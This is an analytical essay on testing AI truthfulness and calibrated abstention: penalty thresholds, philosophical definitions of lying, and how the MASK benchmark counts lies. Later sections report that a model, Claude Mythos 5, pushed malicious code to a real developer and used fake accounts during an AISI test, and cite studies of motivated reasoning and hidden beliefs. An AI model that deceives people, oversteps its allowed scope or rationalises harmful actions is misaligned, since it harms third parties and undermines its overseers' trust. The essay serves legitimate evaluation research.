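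If a model answers a share *c* of the questions and gets a share *a* of those answers right, its average score is *c*(*a* − *t*)/(1 − *t*). A negative score means that *a* is below *t*, and the model would have scored higher by not answering any questions.

### Frontier models respond, but not enough

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models, using the SimpleQA questions. They compared scores at a penalty of 1 when the prompt mentioned the penalty and when it didn't. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent.

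| Model | Penalty not mentioned | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped every model, and Kalai and colleagues report that the models abstained more as *t* rose "in all cases but one". But without the safeguard, all four still answered far too often at penalties of 3 and 9, where their scores were negative. At *t* = 0.75, where the penalty is 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right.

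Under ordinary grading, which looks only at accuracy, a developer would have dropped the safeguard. Without any mention of a penalty, the safeguard cut GPT-5's errors from 44% of the questions to 14%, but it also lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o, an older model, four-option multiple-choice questions and told it to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold. According to Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, it abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was 10%. It should never have abstained, because the most likely of four options has a probability of at least 25%. Moon also describes a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which frontier models refused more often as the penalty for errors grew but still didn't maximise their expected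 score. They chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected value.

All the models in these experiments have successors, and testing the current ones with stated penalties would be cheap. Kalai and colleagues spent under $3,000 on their test.

### Twelve small open models

Moon ran the most careful test of whether models follow the threshold, but on much smaller models. The test used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each saved at three stages of training, for a total of 12 checkpoints. Moon gave them short trivia questions with Kalai and colleagues' rule attached, and in some prompts added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain".

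At *t* = 0.75, where the penalty is 3, that line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. The models abstained because the prompt had named abstaining as a possible reply, not because they had become very careful about the penalty. Even with no scoring rule, the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%. With the line in place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9, and so the penalty from 1 to 9, lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

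Without the line, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the models' abstention rate by 5.5 points. Other changes in wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At *t* = 0.75, the models abstained 35% of the time with one paraphrase of the rule and 10% with another.

A flat abstention rate doesn't prove that a model is ignoring the threshold. If its confidence is below 50% on nearly every question, it should abstain on nearly all of them at both 0.5 and 0.9. The final version of OLMo 3, for example, abstained on 483 of 500 questions at *t* = 0.5, and it got only 32% of those right when Moon made it answer. Still, the models abstained on many questions they could have answered correctly. Moon also had them estimate whether their own answers were correct, adjusted the estimates to match their actual accuracy, and applied the threshold to the result. On average, this method answered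 46% of the questions at *t* = 0.5 and got 71% of those right, while the models had answered 7% on their own.

In a separate experiment, Moon tested models without requiring them to estimate anything. Moon showed each model its own answer, the probability that the answer was right, and the rule, then asked whether to submit the answer. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the checkpoints averaged 0.037. A gradual response to the threshold would also score well below 1, but 0.037 is still very low.

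Larger open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, did somewhat better in this experiment. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46. But when it had to judge its own answers, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention by only 3.4 points. Its ability to compare two numbers in a prompt evidently didn't carry over to questions where it had to supply one of them.

Moon reports similar results from other groups. Wang and colleagues built a test called RiskEval and found that abstention hardly changed as the stated penalty rose. In I-CALM, Zong and colleagues found that models responded much more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. The two forms of the rule are mathematically equivalent, so a model that followed either would follow both. Moon thinks models respond to whether abstaining earns a reward, but respond little to the size of that reward.

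### Models do act on their confidence

Kumaran and colleagues show that a model's confidence has a lot to do with whether it answers, at least for the models they studied. They first asked GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions with no way to abstain and recorded the probability it gave its chosen answer, after a standard correction for overconfidence. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining and a warning that it was better to be safe than sorry.

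GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted which questions it would abstain on far better than their difficulty, their wording, or how easily a search could find relevant text. It was about equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 77%, although nobody had mentioned that figure.

To show that confidence was a cause of abstention, the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They measured how its typical activity differed between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while it worked on new questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they lowered its confidence the most and 7.0% of the time when they raised it the most.

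So the missing part is the link between the stated number and the point at which a model stops answering, and that link is fragile even in bigger models. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma to abstain below a given confidence, using the prompt that had worked for GPT-4o, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. They had to try 20 paraphrases to find a prompt that worked well. A tester who used only the first prompt would have reported that Gemma didn't respond to the threshold.

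### When nobody states the cost

Real users rarely attach a penalty to a question, so a careful model has to work out how bad an error would be. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 15,000 questions, each with its own penalty for error. Half have answers and come from 17 older tests, including TruthfulQA, a 2022 collection of questions that invite common misconceptions. The other half can't be answered because they contain a false premise or leave out something essential, so the model should decline.

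Their scoring also charges for caution. Declining a question that has an answer costs *C*, because the user then has to look elsewhere. With an error cost of *L*, answering is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* and declining is worth −*C*, so a model should answer an answerable question when

*p* ≥ (*L* − *C*)/(1 + *L*).

Lei and colleagues set *C*, the penalty for abstaining, at 2. This lowers the confidence a model needs before answering from 0.99 to 0.97 when the penalty for an error is 99, and from 0.9 to 0.7 when it is 9. The difference matters for any test that doesn't penalize abstaining, because a hospital pharmacist who gets "I don't know" still has a patient to treat.

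In tests of 20 recent models, most of them commercial, newer models often got more answers right without scoring better overall. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61% for GPT-5, but it declined only 62% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 80%, and its overall score was slightly lower. Letting models reason for longer also produced more right answers and fewer appropriate refusals.

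The researchers also gave four of the models one of two extra instructions. A hint about refusing raised the overall score of all four by a good margin. An instruction to consider the risk before answering helped two of them about as much and hardly helped the other two. This seems to repeat Moon's result, since mentioning the option of declining worked more reliably than mentioning the stakes. But half the questions had no answer, so the hint could have worked just by helping models notice that. A fairer test would use only the answerable half and check whether, among equally hard questions, models decline more often when a wrong answer would be more serious.

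### Training a model to follow the number

Training might get a model to follow the threshold if prompting doesn't. Moon fine-tuned the final OLMo 3 model on trivia questions with *t* set at 0.5 or 0.9, teaching it to answer only when its estimated chance of being right was above the threshold. The trained model answered 31% of new questions at 0.5 and none at 0.9, as it should. But at 0.3, which it hadn't seen in training, it answered only 17%, although a lower threshold should have produced more answers. And when Moon also asked it to reply in a few words, the share it answered at 0.75 rose from 1% to more than 90%.

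Training on four thresholds instead of two worked better. The model then answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. It still failed a test that Moon had fixed in advance, mainly because its decisions didn't closely enough match the rule it had been trained on. The request for brevity also still undid its caution.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared two approaches on Qwen3-14B. The first used reinforcement learning to reward right answers and penalise errors according to the threshold, but the variations tried brought no consistent gain. The second left the model's answers alone and trained a separate component to decide which ones to show. On one set of trivia questions, this component showed answers to 30.9%, with an error rate of 14.5% among those shown. A simpler confidence filter showed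 answers to 20.2%, with an error rate of 23.0%. On a second set, the component beat the filter but did worse than never answering.

These results come from small models and modest training runs, so they don't rule out that a frontier developer could succeed. Moon cites work by Mohamadi and colleagues in which a single model trained on many penalties responded weakly to them, while separate models, each trained for one penalty, did well at high penalties. A developer could in principle offer a cautious model to hospitals and a less cautious one to trivia sites.

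### Which beliefs have to stay fixed?

The derivation of *p* > *t* assumes that *p* stays the same whatever the penalty. Moon states this assumption and uses it as a test. Suppose a model declines a question at *t* = 0.75 but answers it at *t* = 0.9. If it follows the rule, the first decision implies that its probability of being right is at most 0.75 and the second implies that it is above 0.9, so no fixed probability fits both. Without the line about abstaining, the 12 checkpoints made inconsistent choices of this kind on 13.5% of questions on average, and one did so on 40.1%.

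A well-behaved model may appear to support invariantism, the view that stakes affect what we should say but never what we know. Its opinion about the drugs stays the same, and only its willingness to state that opinion changes with the stakes.

But the assumption concerns credence, and every side in the dispute can accept it. Fantl and McGrath's argument depends on comparing two people who have the same evidence but different stakes, and they conclude that only one of them knows. Contextualists also hold the subject's epistemic position fixed. A model might have a credence of 0.8 in a true answer, which it gives at *t* = 0.5 and withholds at *t* = 0.9. Defenders of pragmatic encroachment, contextualists and invariantists would all predict the same score for it. A defender of pragmatic encroachment who counts the stakes in the prompt can say that the model knew in the first case and not in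 the second. A contextualist can say that "it knows" became harder to satisfy. An invariantist can say that the model knew both times, or neither time, and was right to withhold the answer when the penalty was 9.

Even the claim that the model's belief stays fixed is true only if "belief" means credence. On Weatherson's earlier view, people believe something outright if taking it for granted wouldn't change their preferences. A model that followed the rule perfectly and had a credence of 0.8 in its answer would then believe it when the threshold was 0.5 but not when it was 0.9. So these tests presuppose only that a penalty is not evidence about the answer. They neither presuppose invariantism nor support it.

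A model's credence surely shouldn't depend on the stakes. Whether two drugs interact doesn't depend on how anyone grades the reply. A model that lowered its credence because the question sounded dangerous would also count the danger twice, since the threshold for answering already reflects it. Suppose the model's evidence supports a credence of 0.995 and the hospital's threshold is 0.99. The model should answer. If it first lowers its estimate to 0.98 out of caution and then applies the threshold, it will abstain, and the hospital will lose an answer that was good enough.

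The assumption may be false for models. Moon allows that stating a threshold could change what a model believes, which would explain some of the inconsistent choices, though noise could explain some too. People seem to adjust their estimates in this way when errors have serious consequences, and models learn from what people write. Kumaran and colleagues provide a little evidence that changing a prompt can affect more than a model's willingness to answer. When they added the option to abstain, GPT-4o's preferred answer among the four real options changed on 18% of the questions. However, they changed the prompt in several ways at once and didn't vary the stakes.

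A tester who records only answers and abstentions can't separate the two explanations. If a model abstains at *t* = 0.75 on a question where its credence was 0.8, it may have misapplied the rule, or its credence may have fallen to 0.7. A method used by Kumaran and colleagues could help. They intervened on Gemma and estimated that 67% of the effect on abstention came through changed confidence in the answers and 26% through a changed tendency to abstain at a given level of confidence. Running the same analysis while varying the stated penalty would show whether higher stakes change a model's confidence or only its policy for abstaining.

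### "I don't know" or "I abstain"?

The philosophical dispute affects one detail of these tests, the wording of the abstention. Many testers tell the model to say "I don't know". Suppose knowing takes 95% reliability for everyone, as in the invariantist's version of the drug example, and the model is right 97% of the time. At *t* = 0.99 it should abstain. But if its answer would have been true, it does know by that fixed standard, and "I don't know" is false. A truthfulness test would then credit the model for a falsehood, though a useful one. If contextualism is right, the same reply could be true, because the penalty has raised the standard.

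A good test doesn't require settling whether knowledge depends on the stakes. A model that answers "I abstain" makes no claim about what it knows, so its answer is true on every theory of knowledge. "I'm about 97% sure they're safe together, which isn't enough for this" would be better still, because the pharmacist could use it. Kalai and colleagues concede that their three categories of right, wrong and abstained don't cover such replies. This is a drawback, because a model that hedges well may help a user more than one that abstains at the right moments.

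### Who should set *t*?

Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. A scoring rule with a single penalty penalizes both errors equally. One example they discuss is a recent "net score" that subtracts one point for each error and so sets *t* at 0.5 for everyone. A threshold of 0.5 is better than 0, but too strict for someone brainstorming quiz answers and far too lax for a hospital.

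Lei and colleagues used language models to set how heavily an error on each question counts. The models compared questions in groups of four and picked those where a failure would have the most and the least serious consequences. On 1,500 of the questions, the resulting ranking correlated fairly well (0.71) with one based on the judgments of 25 people. But an error on the question about the two drugs counts the same whether a student or someone on a ward asks it, so anyone using this method has to decide in advance whose stakes matter.

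The people who will bear the loss, or who are responsible for those who will, are better placed than the tester to choose a threshold. She can leave the choice to them by reporting results at several thresholds, including the share of questions the model answered at each. The hospital can then look at the results for 0.99, and the trivia site at those for 0.5. This follows Jeffrey's advice about the vaccine, and it takes little extra work because the tester can reuse the same questions.

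Stating a threshold in the prompt doesn't help in use if the model doesn't respond to it. Having the model supply a probability and applying the threshold outside the model, as Moon did, then makes more sense. Raising *t* can then only reduce the number of answers, and two users of the same model can set different thresholds without requiring it to hold different beliefs. But the probabilities have to be accurate for the questions being asked. When Moon adjusted the models' estimates using one set of trivia questions and applied them to another, the method answered 29% of the questions at *t* = 0.75 and did worse than never answering. A hospital that wants to set its own threshold therefore needs a set of its own questions with checked answers.

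## When is a false statement a lie and not a mistake?

A truthfulness test marks a false answer as wrong, whatever caused it. Suppose a model tells a pharmacist that two drugs are safe to take together when the combination is dangerous. If the model learned this from a faulty review, it made a mistake, and better training data might have prevented it. But if the model tells everyone else that the combination is dangerous, it had the right information, and people would be inclined to say it lied to the pharmacist. Philosophers disagree about whether a liar has to know that what she says is false or only has to believe it.

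### Believing it false or knowing it false

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the most widely accepted definition, on which a lie is a statement the speaker doesn't believe, made to get someone else to believe it. Viebahn's *What does it take to tell a lie?* describes a slightly stricter requirement as widely accepted, that a liar asserts something she *disbelieves*. The difference matters for a chatbot that makes up a meaning for an acronym, because it may neither believe nor disbelieve its answer and so could meet only the looser requirement. The stricter version is better for telling lies from guesses, so "the belief definition" will mean that version here.

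John Turri, Matthew Benton and Ben Holguín defend a knowledge definition instead. In Holguín's simple version, someone who asserts a claim lies if and only if she knows it is false. This definition has some appeal because beliefs can be weak. Suppose you think it will probably rain on Saturday, but you want company on a walk, so you tell a friend it will be dry. You have misled your friend, but "lied" seems a little strong. A natural explanation is that you didn't know it would rain.

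However, nobody can know that a true statement is false, so on this definition nobody can lie by saying something that turns out to be true. Yet most people in Kneer's experiment said that the receptionist had lied even when his statement happened to be true.

Neri Marsili's *Lying* (2021) gives a series of counterexamples based on a thought experiment about an evil demon. Two people have the same inner lives, but one perceives the real world while a demon feeds the other false experiences. If both try to deceive someone by saying something they think is false, both seem to be lying, even though the demon's victim knows almost nothing about her surroundings. A more ordinary example is a nurse who sees that a clock shows four, when it happens to be four. She tells a colleague that it isn't four yet so that he will keep working. She has still lied, even if she didn't *know* that it was four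 because the clock had stopped.

### The more dangerous falsehood becomes the lesser offence

The knowledge definition has a worse problem when knowing depends on the stakes. Suppose that a model is 97% sure that two drugs are dangerous together, and they are, but it tells both a curious reader and a hospital that they are safe. Suppose also that knowing requires being 90% sure when the reader asks and 99% sure when the hospital asks. By this definition, the model lied to the reader, because it knew that its statement was false, but it made some kind of mistake with the hospital, because there it didn't know. The model was equally sure and used the same words both times, and only its statement to the hospital might have killed someone.

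Contextualists get a different version of this result, because on the knowledge definition the standard for "lied" shifts with the standard for "knows". A blogger with nothing at stake could correctly write that the model lied, but the hospital's investigator could not correctly say so after a patient had died. Grimm's account sets one standard for each topic, so a model that is 97% sure its statement is false could lie about film sequels but not about drugs.

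Defenders of pragmatic encroachment can reply that this argument uses the wrong stakes. The model has to know that the drugs are *dangerous*, and relying on that claim usually does little harm if it is false, because the hospital only changes a prescription unnecessarily. If we count an unnecessary change as a loss of 1 and avoiding a real interaction as a gain of 99, the threshold for knowledge is a probability of 1/100. The model easily met that threshold, so it knew the drugs were dangerous and lied to the hospital.

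This handles the case as described, but whether the model lied still depends on the stakes. If the pharmacist has interaction software on her screen, relying on a warning instead of checking it saves her only a minute. With a gain of 0.01 and a loss of 1, the threshold for relying on "they're dangerous" is 1/1.01, or about 0.99, and the model no longer knows it. The model would then have lied to a hospital without the software but not to one with it.

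### Three ways out

The simplest solution is to adopt the belief definition, but this works only if belief doesn't also depend on the stakes, as it does on Weatherson's earlier account. A tester can avoid this problem by defining belief in terms of credence, with a fixed cut-off. She might say that a model believes a claim is false when it gives the claim a probability below 10%. The number is arbitrary, but it is the same for the reader and the hospital, so a model that is 97% sure the drugs are dangerous lies to both if it says they are safe.

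If the standard for knowing is fixed at 95%, the knowledge definition gives the same verdict in this case. But the nurse with the stopped clock would still not count as lying, and whether a statement is a lie would depend partly on luck. If the model said "safe" about 100 pairs of drugs, each time with 97% confidence that they were dangerous, about three of its statements would be true by accident, so it would have told about 97 lies despite being equally insincere all 100 times.

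We can also add a category for reckless assertion. English law has a similar one. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords held that a false statement can be fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, doesn't believe it, or makes it recklessly, without caring whether it is true. It makes sense for this category to depend on the stakes. Suppose an assertion is reckless if it isn't a lie but the speaker's credence in it is below the threshold that the stakes set for the people likely to rely on it. With the 10% cut-off for lying, the verdicts on a model that says "they're safe together" are as follows.

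| Model's credence that the drugs are safe together | Said to the reader (threshold 0.90) | Said to the hospital (threshold 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Lie | Lie |
| 0.60 | Reckless | Reckless |
| 0.97 | Acceptable | Reckless |
| 0.995 | Acceptable | Acceptable |

A statement marked "acceptable" in the table can still be false, in which case it is an honest mistake. The stakes change the verdict only at 0.97. There the model thinks the drugs are safe, and the stakes determine whether it should have said so without a warning.

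Adding a category for recklessness doesn't by itself solve the problem with making knowledge depend on the stakes. The false statement to the hospital would count as reckless instead of as a mistake, but the same statement to the reader would still count as a lie. The best combination is a definition of lying that doesn't depend on the stakes and a definition of recklessness that does.

### Does a model assert anything?

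On all these definitions, a liar has to state or assert something. An actor who says "I am the Prince of Denmark" isn't lying, because he isn't asserting it. Marsili (2020), in *Lying, speech acts, and commitment*, analyses lying in terms of the commitment a speaker makes by asserting something. Roughly, the speaker is open to criticism if the assertion is false, and has to defend it if challenged.

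In *AI Assertion*, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn apply a similar idea to language models. On their account, a system can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing the world. The people it deals with must also be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms. If a model has only learned to continue text, its outputs don't have that function. Further training for correctness may give its answers the function, but Butlin and Viebahn think people still can't sanction such a model.

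The condition about sanctions is the more doubtful one. If you tell a chatbot that it was wrong, it will usually apologise and change its answer, but nothing obviously happens to it that it would want to avoid. But if a person who felt no shame and had no reputation to lose told you that the bridge ahead was sound, knowing that it wasn't, you would still call it a lie.

Butlin and Viebahn also consider cases in which a person or company asserts something *through* a model. If a pharmacy's chatbot falsely says that two drugs are safe together, the pharmacy has arguably said so, even though nobody there believed the combination was dangerous. If only the pharmacy can assert things and only the model had the information, then the assertion is false but nobody lied. The pharmacy may still be reckless for using a chatbot it hadn't tested.

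In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that ChatGPT produces bullshit rather than lies, using "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, whereas a liar cares what the truth is because she wants to hide it. Since this could suggest that a program has attitudes, they distinguish "soft" bullshit, which only requires a lack of concern for truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. They hold that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind.

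Indifference to the truth fairly describes a chatbot that invents what an acronym stands for. It fits less well with the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, in which two models declined to answer much more often when they were less confident. If a model's confidence that it is right affects whether it answers, the model isn't simply indifferent to being right. A speaker can also be indifferent to the truth and still be lying. A press officer who would deny a data breach whether or not it had happened is indifferent in a way, but if he has read the security report and knows about the breach, his denial is a lie.

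### How MASK counts lies

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a large test of how often language models contradict what they otherwise take to be true. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is made to get someone to accept that statement. It defines the model's belief as the answer the model gives when nothing pushes it to lie, provided that it answers related questions consistently.

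The test has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each starts from a claim with a gap in it, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 {was/was not} above 5%", and the true answer. The procedure then goes like this:

1. The model receives a *pressure prompt*, a situation in which a false statement would serve some purpose, such as writing a press release for an organisation with something to hide.
2. In separate conversations, the testers ask the model about the same claim three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no claims they add two indirect questions.
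3. Another language model reads every reply and records which answer it commits to. "Some people say" doesn't count as committing to anything.
4. A program compares the answer under pressure with the neutral answers. If they differ, the model lied. If the model avoided the question under pressure, it was evasive. If its neutral answers were inconsistent or showed that it didn't know, it had "no belief", and the example can't count as a lie.

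For one group of examples the prompt itself supplies the private facts, so there are no neutral questions.

Ren and colleagues compare the model's belief with the true answer to measure accuracy, but they don't use the true answer in step 4. So although they describe a lie as something "known (or believed)" to be false, their measure of lying requires only that the model believe the statement is false. If a model wrongly believes the poverty rate was below 5%, and says under pressure that it was above 5%, it has lied by this measure even though its statement is true.

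Of the ten leading models with headline figures, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0% of examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 26.6%. GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to lie more. These models all date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are a poor guide to current models, but the method is still worth understanding. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, whose criticisms are discussed below, mention that the developer xAI uses the benchmark in its risk management framework.

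To check the automated grading, the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand at every step where a language model had made the judgment. Their final verdicts matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time. That is accurate enough to show that GPT-4o lied a lot, but much less useful for identifying lies by a model that rarely lies. Suppose the grader is right 86.4% of the time about both lies and non-lies. If a model lies in 45% of examples, about 84% of the examples the grader marks as lies will be lies, but if the model lies in 5%, only about a quarter will be.

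As a further check, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o afterwards whether its statements were true, in a way meant to take it out of its role. Its answers matched the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of the examples the benchmark had marked as clearly honest or dishonest.

### A stricter test finds fewer lies

The "no belief" category prevents unfair accusations of lying, but it also lets a tester reduce the number of statements counted as lies by requiring more consistency. Suppose that a model says something false under pressure in 450 of 1,000 examples, and that it gives its usual answer to each neutral question 97% of the time, independently of its other answers. If one different answer is enough to put an example in the "no belief" category, the expected number of lies counted falls as the tester asks more neutral questions.

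| Neutral questions per example | Share of examples with a consistent belief | Lies counted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | 411 |
| 5 | 86% | 386 |
| 20 | 54% | 245 |
| 100 | 5% | 21 |

The model behaves the same way in every row, but its honesty score, which Ren and colleagues calculate as one minus the share of lies, would rise from 59% to 98%. The problem also appears in their results. The smallest Llama model they tested, with about a billion parameters, had the lowest lie rate, at 13.1%, but it was clearly honest in only 13.9% of examples. It was evasive or had no belief in the other 73%, so it would be wrong to call it the most honest model on the list.

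A better figure is the share of lies among the examples in which the model has a belief. Ren and colleagues also analyse their results this way. In the made-up case, this share is 45% in every row. The share could still be misleading if a strict test for belief left only the claims the model was surest of, because the model might lie about those more or less often than about others.

Repeating the *pressure* prompt has the opposite effect. When the researchers ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a lie if the model lied even once, GPT-4o's lying rate rose from 44.5% to 63.0%. A developer who wanted a good score would therefore repeat only the neutral questions.

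If a tester requires more consistency when more is at stake, the odd result about the hospital reappears in the data. With 5 neutral questions for trivia and 100 for medicine, the model in the table would appear to lie often about films and hardly ever about drugs. Someone who thinks it is especially bad to wrongly accuse a model of lying about medicine has a reason to want more evidence there. But they should report the unproven cases as unproven rather than as "no belief", which sounds like a finding about the model.

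### Is it lying or playing a part?

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt that tests like MASK can show that any particular statement was deceptive. In one MASK example, the prompt casts the model as a secret agent guarding documents beneath the White House after a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, so it seems to have been writing a scene.

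Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether the prompts in MASK resembled ones they would get in real use. The models mostly found them much less plausible than a set of prompts from real users. When asked to guess the job of the person who had written a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher or an engineer. When told to stop role-playing, it nearly always went back to being Gemini. Smith and colleagues admit that their questions may have suggested to the model that the prompts were fictional.

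Ren and colleagues tried to avoid this problem. They left out obviously fictional settings and stock names such as "ABC Company", and wanted texts that could plausibly deceive somebody. An actor's audience also knows that he is acting, but someone who reads a model's press release doesn't know that the model treated it as an exercise. This is a good reason to measure such behaviour and try to stop it, but it doesn't show that the model meant to deceive anyone. MASK doesn't test for that intention, and the researchers assume it from the way they wrote the examples.

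A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and found it very hard to get the model to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. If its answer were compared with the one it gives in a neutral conversation, "I'm Qwen" would be classified as a lie, but it may have been an honest mistake that the prompt caused. For this reason, Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that claim to offer new evidence, which should help with claims about poverty rates. It is harder to be sure what a model believes about its own situation, since the prompt is most of its evidence.

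The last objection is that a false statement may be a reflex. A stick insect fools birds without trying to, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, without considering what its owner will believe. Likewise, a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice probably isn't trying to make her believe anything. To find out, one would have to change what the listener knows. If the model still gives Alice a false figure after she says she has the right one in front of her, it probably isn't following a plan to deceive her.

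Intent matters a great deal to Smith and colleagues because they want to detect *strategic* deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. It matters less for lying. People often say things like "I've read the terms and conditions" out of habit, and these are lies if lying only requires saying something you believe is false. Smith and colleagues consider looking for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent. They think this approach is promising and probably easier, but that role-play and shifting beliefs would still cause trouble.

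They also suggest that better evidence might come from models that carry out tasks. The most convincing proof that someone is deceiving you is that they act against what they tell you, and a model that carries out tasks has much more opportunity to do that than one that only talks.

### What did Mythos 5 know in July?

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left internet access on. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an error in the instructions had put the intended solution off limits. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project and made fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The code was never accepted, and AISI found no real-world harm.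 In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" (reported in Bot Mutiny, *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026).

The claim that the model lied is easy to support in the case of the fake accounts. The programmer Simon Willison quotes AISI's first report, which describes a second account that posed as another human user and endorsed the code. The model had made this user up, so it met any standard for knowing that the user wasn't real, however high the stakes.

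How bad this deception was depends on whom the model thought it was deceiving. Bluffing a character in an exercise is a bit like bluffing at poker. In its reasoning, the model called its targets "personas". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August, AISI was still unsure when the model had understood that its actions were real.

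*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI tried to find out. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took one of these summaries from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model carry on, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

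With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that the attack would do harm and was out of bounds, but it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models compared also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. For some of them, the gap between what they said and what they did was smaller or absent when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

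This has the same structure as MASK, with an action in place of the statement under pressure. It is strong evidence that Mythos 5 would attack when it could read in its notes that the target was real. It is weaker evidence about the July run, when the model had none of the clarifications. The model's own summary at that point even used words like "persona" and "sim", which the researchers replaced with neutral ones for their experiments. With fewer than about four clarifications, the model usually didn't say that the attack was harmful and out of bounds. So by MASK's method, the model probably "believed" in July that the maintainer was part of the exercise. If so, its belief was false, and its reasoning about personas was a mistake and not a lie.

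It was a bad mistake, though. Järviniemi and colleagues list 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. A common one was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers' projects contain these too. Another was that the date was 2026, which was the actual year. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that let the model continue, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Claude models did. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded reasoning that helped to finish tasks, but say their evidence is indirect.

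Recklessness describes the attack better than lying does. Suppose the model was 90% sure the maintainer was simulated. It then took a 10% chance of attacking a real stranger to gain a point in an exercise. If that harm is even 99 times the gain, the model needed to be 99% sure to justify the attack.

The replays with clarifications are harder to interpret, because the copy of the model that answered the question wasn't the copy that attacked. The attacking copy may also have believed the maintainer was real and attacked anyway, or the model may not have considered the matter until someone asked. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

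The role-play problem also remains. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. But in 89% of its runs, Astra's reasoning correctly described the results it was getting as fabricated. Its attacks still violated its instructions, but they don't show what it would do to someone it took to be real.

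One further experiment comes closest to showing what the attacking copy believed. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer after every turn. The model started with notes saying that the maintainer was real, but as the task went on, it answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. Nothing it had found supported this. If its answers were sincere, it gradually lost the belief that should have made it stop, rather than keeping that belief and acting against it.

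## How sure must we be before relying on a claim about a model's hidden beliefs?

Mythos 5's answers to AISI's questions show what the model believed only if it answered sincerely. A model with something to hide could give the same answers, so researchers have looked for ways to find out what a model believes without relying on what it says.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem with a story about an AI system that guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault, which has more machinery than a person could operate. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

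In some of those videos the diamond is safe, and in others a thief has taken it and tampered with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. The two kinds of video look the same, but the predictor could hardly have predicted the second kind without working out that someone would tamper with the camera. Information like this, which a model has and uses but does not report, is called latent knowledge.

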